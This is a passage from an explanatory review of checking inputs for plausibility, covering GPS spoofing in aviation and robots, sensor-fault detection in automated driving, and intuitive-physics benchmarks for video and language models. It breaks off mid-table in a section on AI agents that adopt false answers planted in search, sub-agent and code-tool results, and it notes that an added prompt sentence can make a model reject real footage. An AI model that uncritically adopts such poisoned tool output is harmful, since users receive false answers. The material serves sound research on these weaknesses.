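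Their example is a robot that finds its position from the signal strength of three radio towers. Its model assumes that a tower with strength s at its source has strength

r = s / (1 + d²)

at distance d. Each reading gives a distance, and so a circle around that tower, and the robot should be where the three circles meet. A set of readings is implausible if the circles have no common point. It is also implausible if a signal is stronger than the tower's supposed source strength, because no distance could produce that.

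For example, the towers are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), each with a source strength of 100. The robot is at (3, 4), and an attacker wants the robot to estimate its position as (5, 5).

| Tower | True squared distance | Squared distance from the false position | Source strength the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | 50 | 51 |
| (10, 0) | 65 | 50 | 129 |
| (0, 10) | 45 | 50 | 90 |

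If the attacker changes only the first tower's reading, the circles no longer meet and the robot can reject the readings. If the attacker changes all three as in the table, the circles meet at (5, 5). By repeating this at every step, the attacker can try to steer the robot to a destination the attacker has chosen while the robot's internal estimate shows it arriving at its own goal.

Medici and colleagues assume an unusually strong attacker, which knows the complete state of the world and faces a robot with no defenses against spoofing. The robot is also unusually easy to fool because it computes its position from the current readings alone, so it has no basis for rejecting even a sudden jump across the map. A robot that also tracked its own movements would find such a jump implausible, though a patient attacker could avoid detection by shifting the false position gradually.

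Adding the scenario "someone has altered the towers" would not help the robot find its way. If all three source strengths are unknown, every position fits every set of readings, so the robot needs information from outside the three towers.

### Defenses against consistent lies

The most direct way to check a sensor is to compare it with one that works on a different physical principle, like the radar confirmation that Petrov lacked in 1983. An aircraft's inertial system measures acceleration and rotation from inside the aircraft, so false radio signals don't affect it. However, its errors grow with time, and it can only expose a false position that differs from its own estimate by more than those errors. An attacker who shifts the false position slowly enough can keep the difference too small to detect.

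A second remedy is to authenticate the signal. Europe's Galileo satellites protect their navigation data cryptographically, so a receiver can confirm that the data came from Galileo and that nobody has altered them. But an attacker can capture genuine signals and rebroadcast them from another place, a technique called meaconing. The data still pass the cryptographic check, which doesn't verify when the signals arrive. Because the rebroadcast signals take the wrong path and arrive at the wrong time, the receiver computes a wrong position or time.

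Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure specific to replay in 2009. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks for their effect in the readings. Suppose it nudges a heater up or down at random every minute, and each nudge should change the thermometer reading by 0.2 degrees. Measurement noise of 0.5 degrees hides the effect of any single nudge. So the controller predicts the temperature without the nudges, subtracts the prediction from each reading, and flips the sign of the difference whenever the nudge was downward. After 100 minutes, these differences should average about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.05. If the readings are a recording, the average should be near zero, because the recording contains the effects of old nudges, which match the new ones only by chance.

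The nudges disturb the process a little, and stronger ones expose false readings sooner but disturb it more. They also have to stay secret, because an intruder who can see the commands and knows how the plant responds can add the expected response to the false readings. A GPS receiver can't use this method on the satellites because it only receives signals.

### False terrain warnings in the cockpit

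Civil aviation now routinely faces spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals. Jamming, by contrast, drowns out the real signals. *Jammertest* (European Space Agency, 2026) explains the difference using the blue dot on a phone's map, which turns gray and disappears under jamming but stays visible in the wrong place under spoofing.

Crews usually notice jamming quickly. Avionics generally detect it and often alert the pilots, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a paper from CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers. In *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may not recognize it at once. No specific cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

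Spoofing can be especially harmful to the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds a "pull up" alarm if the aircraft is about to hit something. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations explains in *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025) that the predictive part of this system takes its position directly from the satellite receiver. A false position can therefore set off an alarm when there is no mountain ahead. It can also suppress a real alarm, which is worse because the pilots then have nothing to make them suspect a problem.

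EASA's bulletin of July 2026 lists false pull-up alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led crews to climb rapidly without coordinating with controllers. Pull-up alerts take priority over warnings of other aircraft, so a crew that climbs in response to a false alert may be slower to learn of an airplane above.

A crew cruising at 11,000 meters can easily refute such an alarm, because the highest mountain on Earth is 8,849 meters high and the aircraft's pressure altimeter doesn't rely on satellites. At 900 meters, in cloud and among hills, the same alarm could come from a spoofed receiver or a real hillside. The crew can't use the altimeter to determine which, and they have only seconds to react.

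Aircraft often already carry the instruments that could expose a false satellite position. Most airliners combine satellite positions with inertial and radio data, but IFALPA notes that some designs give the satellite data precedence. The navigation system can then adopt a false position even though its other sources are valid and accurate. Crews can often remove GPS from the navigation computer's inputs, but *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, a 2024 document from an industry workgroup, points out that this doesn't protect the terrain warning system.

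Some sources that look independent rely on the same data. Airliners broadcast their satellite-derived positions to air traffic control, so when a position is false, a controller who relies on the broadcasts sees the same error as the crew. Radar gives the controller a separate measurement. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, also recommends a ground-based low-altitude alarm that uses the pressure altitude from the aircraft's transponder and needs no satellite data.

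### What crews are told to do

For jamming, EASA advises crews to verify their position by other means, confirm that the radio beacons they need are available, and be ready to switch to procedures that don't use satellites. For spoofing, it also advises them to watch the navigation system's own estimate of its position error and compare satellite time with another clock. Comparing clocks can reveal spoofing because a spoofed receiver may show the wrong time or date, but it doesn't help if the spoofer gets the time right.

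IATA wants crews to check their location with air traffic control before troubleshooting. IFALPA tells pilots who continue an approach in clear weather to check visually for obstacles and dangerous terrain. If a navigation alert comes during an approach in cloud, IFALPA says it is safe to fly a missed approach that doesn't depend on satellites.

None of this fits easily with how pilots learn to handle alarms. In *GPS Interference*, the US Federal Aviation Administration names trusting the instruments and following standard procedures as two fundamental principles. When spoofing sets off repeated terrain alarms, pilots must either ignore them or carry out the mandatory evasive maneuvers. They can't mute or turn down the spoken warnings.

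*GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* suggests switching off the terrain system's look-ahead function at cruise altitude to prevent false alerts, if the operator's procedures allow it. This is sensible at 11,000 meters, where the function is of little use, but the effects of spoofing can continue after the spoofing stops. IATA looked at about 370,000 flights and found that receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference in a significant number of cases. In half an hour an aircraft can leave cruise altitude and begin its approach, where it needs the terrain system most. According to IFALPA, the effects may even appear on the aircraft's next flight.

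False alarms can also change how pilots respond to later ones. IFALPA warns that a pilot who has had one "may be tempted to disregard a similar, but real, warning later". The FAA's guide for pilots, as summarized in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects. These are experts' judgments of the risk, and they don't measure how often crews have ignored a genuine alarm. In a workgroup survey published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, about 70% of almost 2,000 flight crew members rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme, though worried people may have been more likely to answer.

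### How common the interference is

GPS interference is common, although official figures on it count different things. IATA's figures come from data that aircraft record automatically, so they are more consistent than voluntary reports. From August 2021 to December 2025, aircraft in its program lost the GPS signal about 1.5 million times across 30.7 million flights.

| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
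|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The small rise in 2025 doesn't show that spoofing has leveled off, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position without ever registering a loss. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing, but its incident reports do separate spoofing from jamming. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* quotes increases of 67% in reported jamming and 193% in reported spoofing compared with 2023. Some of the increase in spoofing reports could come from crews learning to recognize and report it.

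EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. Both figures can be right only if the two groups defined or detected events very differently, so neither is a good basis for estimating the probability that a particular alarm is false.

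An agency with continuous monitoring could give crews a better estimate. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and how to reduce them. The FAA also had no defined way to monitor and detect all such threats in real time. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations.

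GAO's follow-up article, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), reports that FAA officials blamed budget constraints. The agency can investigate an incident only after it is reported. The article attributes interference around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing. The interference confused air traffic controllers, delayed more than 230 departures, and forced pilots to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance. A separate incident in Denver that year, which GAO classes as jamming, made navigation less accurate and affected onboard safety systems.

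GAO's report also covers the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange. Weak authentication and encryption make these messages vulnerable to forgery, and an attacker could send a false cancellation of a flight's clearance. A residual test would be little use against such a message, because controllers do cancel clearances and a cancellation violates no law of physics. To verify it, the crew would have to ask the controller through another channel.

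### A cockpit warning about the signal itself

ESA's *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)* describes an add-on being developed for the Airbus A320 that would tell crews when to distrust their satellite position. It is based on a receiver that the German Aerospace Center has tested in flight. The avionics company f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS leads the project, which began in September 2025. ESA says that technology robust against jamming and spoofing exists but that none of it is yet qualified for commercial aviation.

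The partners presented the results of the first phase on 22 October 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). Warnings would appear on the electronic flight bag, the device pilots use to read charts and documents. This avoids rebuilding the aircraft's electronics and should make installation easier.

JASPER will not replace the existing receivers, which limits what it can do. A terrain system connected to one of them could still receive the false position and sound its alarm. The crew would then hear "pull up" from one system and read on another that the satellite signal is suspect. The signal warning is valuable in cruise, where it supports what the altimeter already shows. Near the ground, treating it as permission to ignore the alarm could be dangerous, because an aircraft with a spoofed receiver can still be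 flying toward a hill.

### Objects on the road

Automated driving systems have to check the output of neural networks that detect vehicles and pedestrians, because these networks can report nonexistent objects or miss real ones without any sign of a fault. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) presents checks for roadside sensors that help automated vehicles detect objects farther away.

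Their system tests each sensor's report against what that sensor could have observed, compares sensors that should see the same object, and then tests the combined picture against rules about how objects behave. Earlier researchers had used such physical rules, for instance that two vehicles can't overlap and that a vehicle can't turn too sharply for its speed. A car that appears to take a curve with a 50-meter radius at 30 meters per second would need a sideways acceleration of 30² / 50 = 18 meters per second squared. That is nearly twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than ordinary tires can provide, so the tracked motion is almost certainly wrong.

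For each reported object, the system divides its belief between "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown". It multiplies three factors for whether the sensor was in a position to know: its general reliability, whether the object was within its field of view, and whether something blocked the line of sight. Call the product A. It multiplies three other plausibility factors to get B. The weights are then

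exists = A × B

does not exist = A × (1 − B)

unknown = 1 − A

Suppose a sensor with a reliability of 0.9 and a range of 100 meters reports an object 150 meters away. The method's distance formula lowers the field-of-view factor to 0.37, so A is 0.33 if nothing blocks the view. With B at 0.8, the weights are about 0.26 for "exists", 0.07 for "does not exist" and 0.67 for "unknown". The system treats the report as poor evidence, not as evidence that the road is empty. If the object were within range but B were only 0.2, the weight for "does not exist" would be 0.72.

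Keeping "unknown" separate from "real" and "false" protects against the common mistake of treating a doubtful report as false. That mistake could cause a vehicle to drive into an object that one badly placed sensor had correctly detected.

Geissler and colleagues also collect the results over time to diagnose the sensors. They looked at three kinds of fault from real roadside installations: a sensor that points in the wrong direction, one that reports too many false objects, and one that misses too many real ones, perhaps because its surface is dirty. When they simulated these faults, each left a characteristic pattern in the plausibility scores. A pattern is more informative than a single bad score because it can distinguish a faulty sensor from one strange event. But they tested only faults they had chosen in advance.

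They suggest that later versions could check whether vehicles obey traffic rules, or learn normal patterns of movement from data. These checks need more care than checks against physics, because real vehicles can fail them. No car can take that 50-meter curve at 30 meters per second, but a car can drive the wrong way down a highway. A system that discarded the wrong-way car as a sensor error would ignore a serious hazard.

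## Judging whether a scene is physically possible

The check on the 50-meter curve works because an engineer wrote the rule in advance. Nobody could write rules for everything a camera might record, so researchers have been testing whether networks learn such rules from video.

One test of whether an AI system can judge physical possibility comes from research on infants. Because infants can't answer questions, psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method. They show an infant two versions of the same event, one possible and one impossible (such as a ball rolling through a wall), and measure how long the infant looks at each. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible one. The two versions differ only in the event that breaks the rule, so a brighter color or a faster ball can't explain the longer look.

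### Surprise as prediction error

For a video model, prediction error can take the place of looking time. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts a representation of the missing pixels, a list of numbers that another part of the network computes from them, rather than the pixels themselves. This lets it ignore unpredictable details.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave the trained model the first frames of a clip and had it predict the representation of the next ones. Its surprise at that moment is the latent prediction error:

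surprise = Σ |predicted − actual|

The sum includes every number in the representation. The researchers calculated it at successive points in each clip and averaged the results. They counted the clip with the higher average as the model's choice for the impossible one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated but covers more kinds of event, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses video of real objects. Networks with random weights, a model that predicts pixels, and two large models that answer in text all scored close to chance. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still got more than 70% of pairs right on every property in IntPhys.

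On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA model was right 98% of the time about whether objects need support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. But it was not significantly better than they were on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

The headline scores are also best cases, because Garrido and colleagues picked the number of starting frames that worked best for each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested the original V-JEPA on GRASP with one fixed setting and got 50.7%. The fixed setting probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Garrido and colleagues found that fixing it lowered V-JEPA's performance only slightly. Further training on video raised the score to 55.6%, and adding physical time series to the training raised it to 57.8%.

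### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, so *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. It tests four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another.

The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either changes course or rolls straight on. The two possible clips show the ball changing course when the path is blocked and rolling straight on when it is clear. Each movement therefore appears in one possible clip and one impossible clip, so a model can't do well just by rating sudden turns as implausible.

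V-JEPA's score fell from 98% on the old benchmark to 54% on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, did best among the models at 57.5%, and the best model that answers in text, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6%. People got 96.4%, though the comparison favored the models because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from many settings.

*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores from 2026. It uses four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns a video frame into a point in a high-dimensional space, so a video becomes a path through that space. Ordinary motion tends to give a smooth path, while an object that vanishes or jumps makes the path uneven. The method measures this unevenness and picks the video with the more uneven path in each pair as the impossible one.

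| Method on IntPhys 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, prediction error | 57.5% |
| GEOPHYS, one image network | 59–62% |
| GEOPHYS, majority vote of four | 77.5% |
| GEOPHYS, most confident of four | 93.3% |
| People | 96.4% |

The majority vote is a safer figure than the 93.3%. According to the paper, the 93.3% comes from following whichever network is most confident. That network would have to be right 93% of the time, although each network alone is right only about 60% of the time. If four networks had that accuracy and made independent errors, all four would be wrong on only about 2% of pairs. A score in the nineties is therefore roughly what one would get by counting a pair as solved whenever any network got it right, which requires already knowing the answers.

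Internò and colleagues don't claim that the image networks understand physics. They also point out that a clip played backward traces the same path as the original. A clip of a glass falling and shattering would therefore get the same score as the reversed clip, in which the shards rise and form a glass.

### One clip at a time

An experiment can compare two versions of a scene, but a security camera or a car records only one. A system using that recording has to compare its prediction error with a fixed threshold, and the error also rises when a scene is hard to predict, even if nothing impossible happens.

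*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) found that V-JEPA 2's prediction error can be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one. The rendered scenes showed a ball above either a solid platform or an opening, and the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. In both scenes, the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped. This was correct over the opening, where the stopped ball was hanging in midair, but wrong over the platform, where the ball that kept falling passed through solid material.

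The researchers then chose a threshold using separate scenes, which gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on possible and impossible clips) of 53.9%. Their published figures imply roughly these rates.

| Scene | What the ball does | Possible? | Flagged as impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Stops | Yes | 100% |
| Platform | Falls through | No | 54% |
| Opening | Falls | Yes | 38% |
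| Opening | Stops in midair | No | 99% |

Someone who tested only the opening would conclude that the method works fairly well.

Appearance also affects prediction error. In tests of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model on different videos, shifting the colors of a whole clip lowered the error, although the physics stayed the same. Replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually raised the error, even though a motionless scene should be the easiest kind to predict.

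The model's representations may still contain information about physics that the prediction error doesn't reflect. Researchers look for it by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the representations. Hristov and colleagues' probe correctly distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips 57.9% of the time, while a similar probe identified a clip's visual style, out of four options, 97.7% of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed both models that generate video and models that only encode it, and all of them scored between about 55% and 68%.

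A better probe can find more information in the same model. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), replacing the simplest kind of probe with one that could relate moments in time raised V-JEPA 2's score from 41 to 78. These scores aren't comparable with the accuracies above. Shuffling the frames cut the better probe's score by 24 points, so much of the information it used was in the order of events.

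### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take a video and a question and reply in text. They can explain what is wrong with a clip, which would help a person decide whether to trust a warning that the scene is impossible. But the wording of a question can give away the answer.

*TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ImplausiBench, a test designed to be harder to answer without watching the video. The researchers collected 150 real clips and used video generators to make an impossible counterpart to each one from the same first frame. Both clips in a pair share a question with seven possible answers, which the researchers rewrote whenever a language model could guess correctly without the video. This removed most of the clues, but GPT-4o still chose correctly about 22% of the time without the video, compared with 14% for random guessing. On an older collection,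 *Impossible Videos*, it scored 51% without the video, compared with 20% for random guessing.

In the main test, the models said in their own words whether the events obeyed physics and why, and people judged the answers.

| Model | Correct on impossible clips | Correct on real clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, original | 3.3% | 98.7% |
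| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, TRAVL training | 52.7% | 47.3% |

TRAVL is a training method that adds components for tracking points from frame to frame. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for both real and impossible clips, so the added components help. Compared with the original model, the trained model gained accuracy on impossible clips but lost about as much on real ones, and the average went from 51% to 50%. Motamed and colleagues argue that the original model's score on real clips is misleading because it called almost everything real. That is true, but a user who switched to the trained model would get wrong answers on about half of real clips.

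*PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found a similar trade-off without any training. It asked models whether clips from *Impossible Videos* were physically plausible, and varied only what the models were told about the clips' origin. When told nothing about the origin, InternVL2.5-26B correctly judged 65% of the impossible clips and 78% of the real ones. These figures changed to 82% and 60% when the model was told that the clip might be generated, and to 90% and 52% when it was told that the clip definitely was. The average of the two figures stayed at about 71%.

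### A lower threshold or better discrimination

One can think of such a model as giving each clip a suspicion score and calling it impossible if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more impossible clips but also flags more possible ones. If the model discriminates better, the scores of possible and impossible clips overlap less, so it can catch more impossible clips without flagging more possible ones.

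Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of impossible clips flagged) − z(share of possible clips flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. A model that can't distinguish the clips has a d′ of 0.

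The table applies this formula to published results, including those in *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Their method finds three relevant physical rules in a library of examples and gives them to a model with a description of the clip. The LLaVA-NeXT results come from a simpler test in which the model only had to label each clip as plausible or implausible. The tests use different clips, so d′ is comparable only within each test.

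| Test | Model | Impossible clips flagged | Possible clips flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Videos | InternVL2.5-26B, no information | 65% | 22% | 1.16 |
| | Told "may be generated" | 82% | 40% | 1.17 |
| | Told "is generated" | 90% | 48% | 1.35 |
| ImplausiBench | LLaVA-NeXT, original | 10% | 1% | 0.94 |
| | With TRAVL | 84% | 43% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | Qwen3-VL, asked directly | 2% | 5% | −0.41 |
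| | With PhysMRV | 50% | 34% | 0.41 |
| PhyDetEx's own test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57% | 14% | 1.28 |
| | With PhyDetEx training | 76% | 11% | 1.93 |

The first prompt change did almost nothing except lower the threshold for calling a clip impossible. It raised detection of impossible clips by 17 percentage points and false alarms on real clips by 18, leaving d′ unchanged. The second prompt raised d′ slightly, but chance could explain the increase. TRAVL increased detection from 10% to 84%, but most of that gain also came from a lower threshold.

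*PhyDetEx* concludes from the prompt experiment that the models have a latent understanding of physics but don't use it because they assume the clips are real. The constant d′ is consistent with the models having some ability from the start, but that ability may not be an understanding of physics. In *Impossible Videos*, all the possible clips are real footage and all the impossible ones are generated, so a model could do quite well by noticing that a clip looks artificial. A prompt that mentions generated video would encourage this.

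To counter this shortcut, the same researchers built a test in which some of the possible clips are generated too. They also trained a model on 2,588 pairs, each consisting of a real clip and a generated version in which one physical event is made impossible. On the new test, the last in the table, the trained model got better at telling possible clips from impossible ones, since it caught more impossible clips and flagged fewer possible ones. Some of the possible clips are still real film, though, so looking artificial may still have been a partial clue.

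PhysMRV also improved discrimination, from a low starting point. When asked directly, Qwen3-VL flagged possible clips slightly more often than impossible ones. With retrieved rules, it flagged impossible clips more often, but it was still correct only 58% of the time on average. All these vision-language models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well score higher, but evaluations will still need to report both error rates.

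A lower threshold is sometimes justified, because someone with good reason to expect fakes should need less evidence to call a clip fake. But in the *PhyDetEx* experiment, the prompt was false for the real clips, and the model rejected nearly half of them. Anyone who can add a sentence to such a model's instructions could therefore make it reject some real footage.

### Familiar objects in misleading places

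Self-driving cars and robots also encounter scenes in which every object is real and familiar but the arrangement is misleading. The standard example is a truck carrying traffic lights. A detector that reports traffic lights is correct, and an out-of-distribution score may stay low because the lights look like those in the training data. But a car that treats them as signals could brake for them on a highway. A physical check could help here, since a light moving at highway speed can't be controlling a junction. It would not help with a stop sign printed on a billboard, because real stop signs are stationary too.

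In 2023 Amine Elhafsi and colleagues proposed using a language model to catch these cases, which they called semantic anomalies. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, a program turns the list into text, and the language model reasons about whether anything on it could make the car drive incorrectly. They tested this in a driving simulator with trucks carrying traffic lights and stop signs on billboards. The method depends heavily on the text. If the list has separate entries for "truck" and "traffic light", it omits the crucial fact that the lights are on the truck.

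Speed is another difficulty. If the language model takes two seconds to answer, a car traveling at 30 meters per second has gone 60 meters by then. Rohan Sinha and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a two-stage system. A fast stage compares a numerical summary of the scene with summaries of normal scenes and flags large differences. A slower language model then decides whether the car should switch to a safe fallback, such as pulling over, while the car's planner makes sure the fallback remains possible. However, the fast stage is an out-of-distribution detector, so the slower model never receives a misleading scene whose summary looks normal.

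### Possible events that make no sense as a plan

To judge that traffic lights are cargo, a system needs some knowledge of why people put things where they do. The video benchmarks hardly test this. All four principles in IntPhys 2 concern objects rather than people's goals.

A scene can obey physics and still be suspicious. Suppose a camera films a courier who carries a parcel to a door, waits a minute, carries it back to the van, and then does the same at the next nine houses. The courier may have the wrong addresses or may be checking which houses are empty, or someone may have staged the film. Because every step is physically possible, a model with a perfect score on IntPhys 2 might find nothing wrong, just as a perfect model of rocket flight would have found nothing wrong with five missiles.

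The infant method can also test this kind of judgment. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animated circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle, then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, although they had seen the jump many times and the straight path was new. The jump was physically possible in both scenes, but without the barrier it had no purpose.

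Like IntPhys 2, this experiment uses the same movement in two scenes, and the movement makes sense in only one of them. Researchers have adapted the experiment to test AI systems, using simple animated characters. To pass these tests, a system needs a model of the characters' intentions as well as a model of how objects move, and high scores on the physics benchmarks are not evidence that it has a model of intentions.

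## How language models treat implausible reports and tool results

A language model usually can't observe the events it reads about. It receives a search result, a summary or a program's output, and its world model is what it learned from text. To catch a false report, it has to represent the difference between an unlikely event and an impossible one, and that difference has to affect its answer.

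### Impossible sentences with high probability

Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. A simple test of a model's knowledge is whether it assigns higher probabilities to descriptions of possible events than to descriptions of impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to pairs of sentences that differ in one word.

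One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings. "Doctor" is typical, "patient" and "guest" are unusual but possible, and "medication" and "stamp" are impossible because objects don't discover anything. Of these last four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to disease. The table shows how often two of the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, across 154 English pairs of each type. Guessing would score 50%.

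| Possible ending against impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor against stamp | 100% | 100% |
| Doctor against medication | 98% | 94% |
| Patient against medication | 79% | 73% |
| Guest against stamp | 79% | 75% |
| Guest against medication | 31% | 17% |

In the last comparison, every model scored between 17% and 43% in English. On 57 similar pairs in Mandarin, the scores ranged from 22% to 50%. Larger models did no better. The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many points in training. Its scores on the other comparisons rose during training, but its scores on this one never rose above chance.

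The probability of a sentence measures how likely someone is to write it, which depends on more than whether the event could happen. "Medication" is a likely word in a sentence about disease, and common words get higher probabilities than rare ones. The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a living thing can do, and it used models that had not yet been trained to answer questions. It shows that sentence probability is a poor plausibility check, but a model could still have relevant knowledge that these probabilities obscure.

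### Plausibility inside the network

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for that knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They sorted events into four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday, which makes no sense in any world).

To find how a model represents the difference between two categories, they gave it many pairs of sentences, one from each category, and recorded the activations at the final period. They then averaged the differences:

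v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the activations for the two sentences in a pair, and v is a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they computed r · v for each sentence and assigned the one with the larger value to the first category. They found the directions using one dataset and tested them on others with different kinds of impossibility, such as a person being born with wings.

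In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability in every comparison. They also worked on the type of sentence that had misled the models in the earlier study. For example, they separated research funded by a traveler from research funded by a microscope, while sentence probabilities were systematically higher for the microscope.

The directions also fit people's judgments. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared these predictions with ones based on sentence probability. These examples are from Gemma 2 9B, the model that did worst in the previous table.

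| Someone is about to... | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The two studies are therefore compatible. The models represent plausibility, but their word probabilities also depend on topic and word frequency. However, the researchers needed labeled examples to find the directions, and a model can contain information that it doesn't use when it answers. Adding the directions to a model's activations made its text more improbable or impossible, which is preliminary evidence that they affect output. The distinction between improbable and impossible, which matters most for judging a strange report, was the last to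 emerge, both during training and as models got larger.

### False search results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects AI agents from false information. They gave 14 models one of three tools: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarized documents), or a program that ran the agent's code. They then altered the part of each result that was relevant to the answer.

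The *adoption rate* is how often an agent includes planted false content from a tool in its final answer. The rate could be high because the agent has no other source of information, so the researchers also measured the *override rate*. This is the adoption rate on questions that the agent answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

The web search experiment used 418 factual questions and three kinds of planted false answer. The first was a plausible error, meaning an answer that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. The second was an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an absurd value, such as the year 54543 in place of 1971. The third was the correct answer to a different question, so a search result might name "11" as the German chancellor.

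| Tool and planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible error | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented name or absurd value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code: wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

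If the agents had copied whatever the search returned, the first three adoption rates would be about equal. The fall from 68.0% to 12.6% shows that the agents were applying some kind of unreliable plausibility check. The order also makes sense, because an unknown name is only unfamiliar and could belong to a chancellor who took office after the model's training, while "11" is incoherent as the name of a head of government. The categories do not fit this distinction exactly, since the year 54543 is incoherent too, and an answer borrowed from another question may happen to be the right type.

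Adopting a plausible error is often reasonable. Suppose a model's memory is right with probability m, the search is right with probability t, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the search is the one that is right are

t(1 − m) / (m(1 − t))

The 14 models averaged about 55% on these questions without a tool. With m = 0.55 and a search that is right 95% of the time, the odds are about 15 to 1 in favor of the search. On a question the model knows well, with m = 0.97, the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1, so the model should slightly prefer its own answer. An agent that always trusted its memory would also miss every change since its training, so agents sometimes need to defer to tools.

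The agents did not weigh the two sources this way. On questions they could answer alone, they adopted plausible errors 53.9% of the time when the answer was labeled as never changing and 56.1% of the time when it was labeled as fast-changing. A change in the facts since training could well explain a surprising result about a fast-changing answer, but not about one that never changes. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

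Larger models had the same problem. The researchers gave four of them 90 of the questions, with plausible errors only.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
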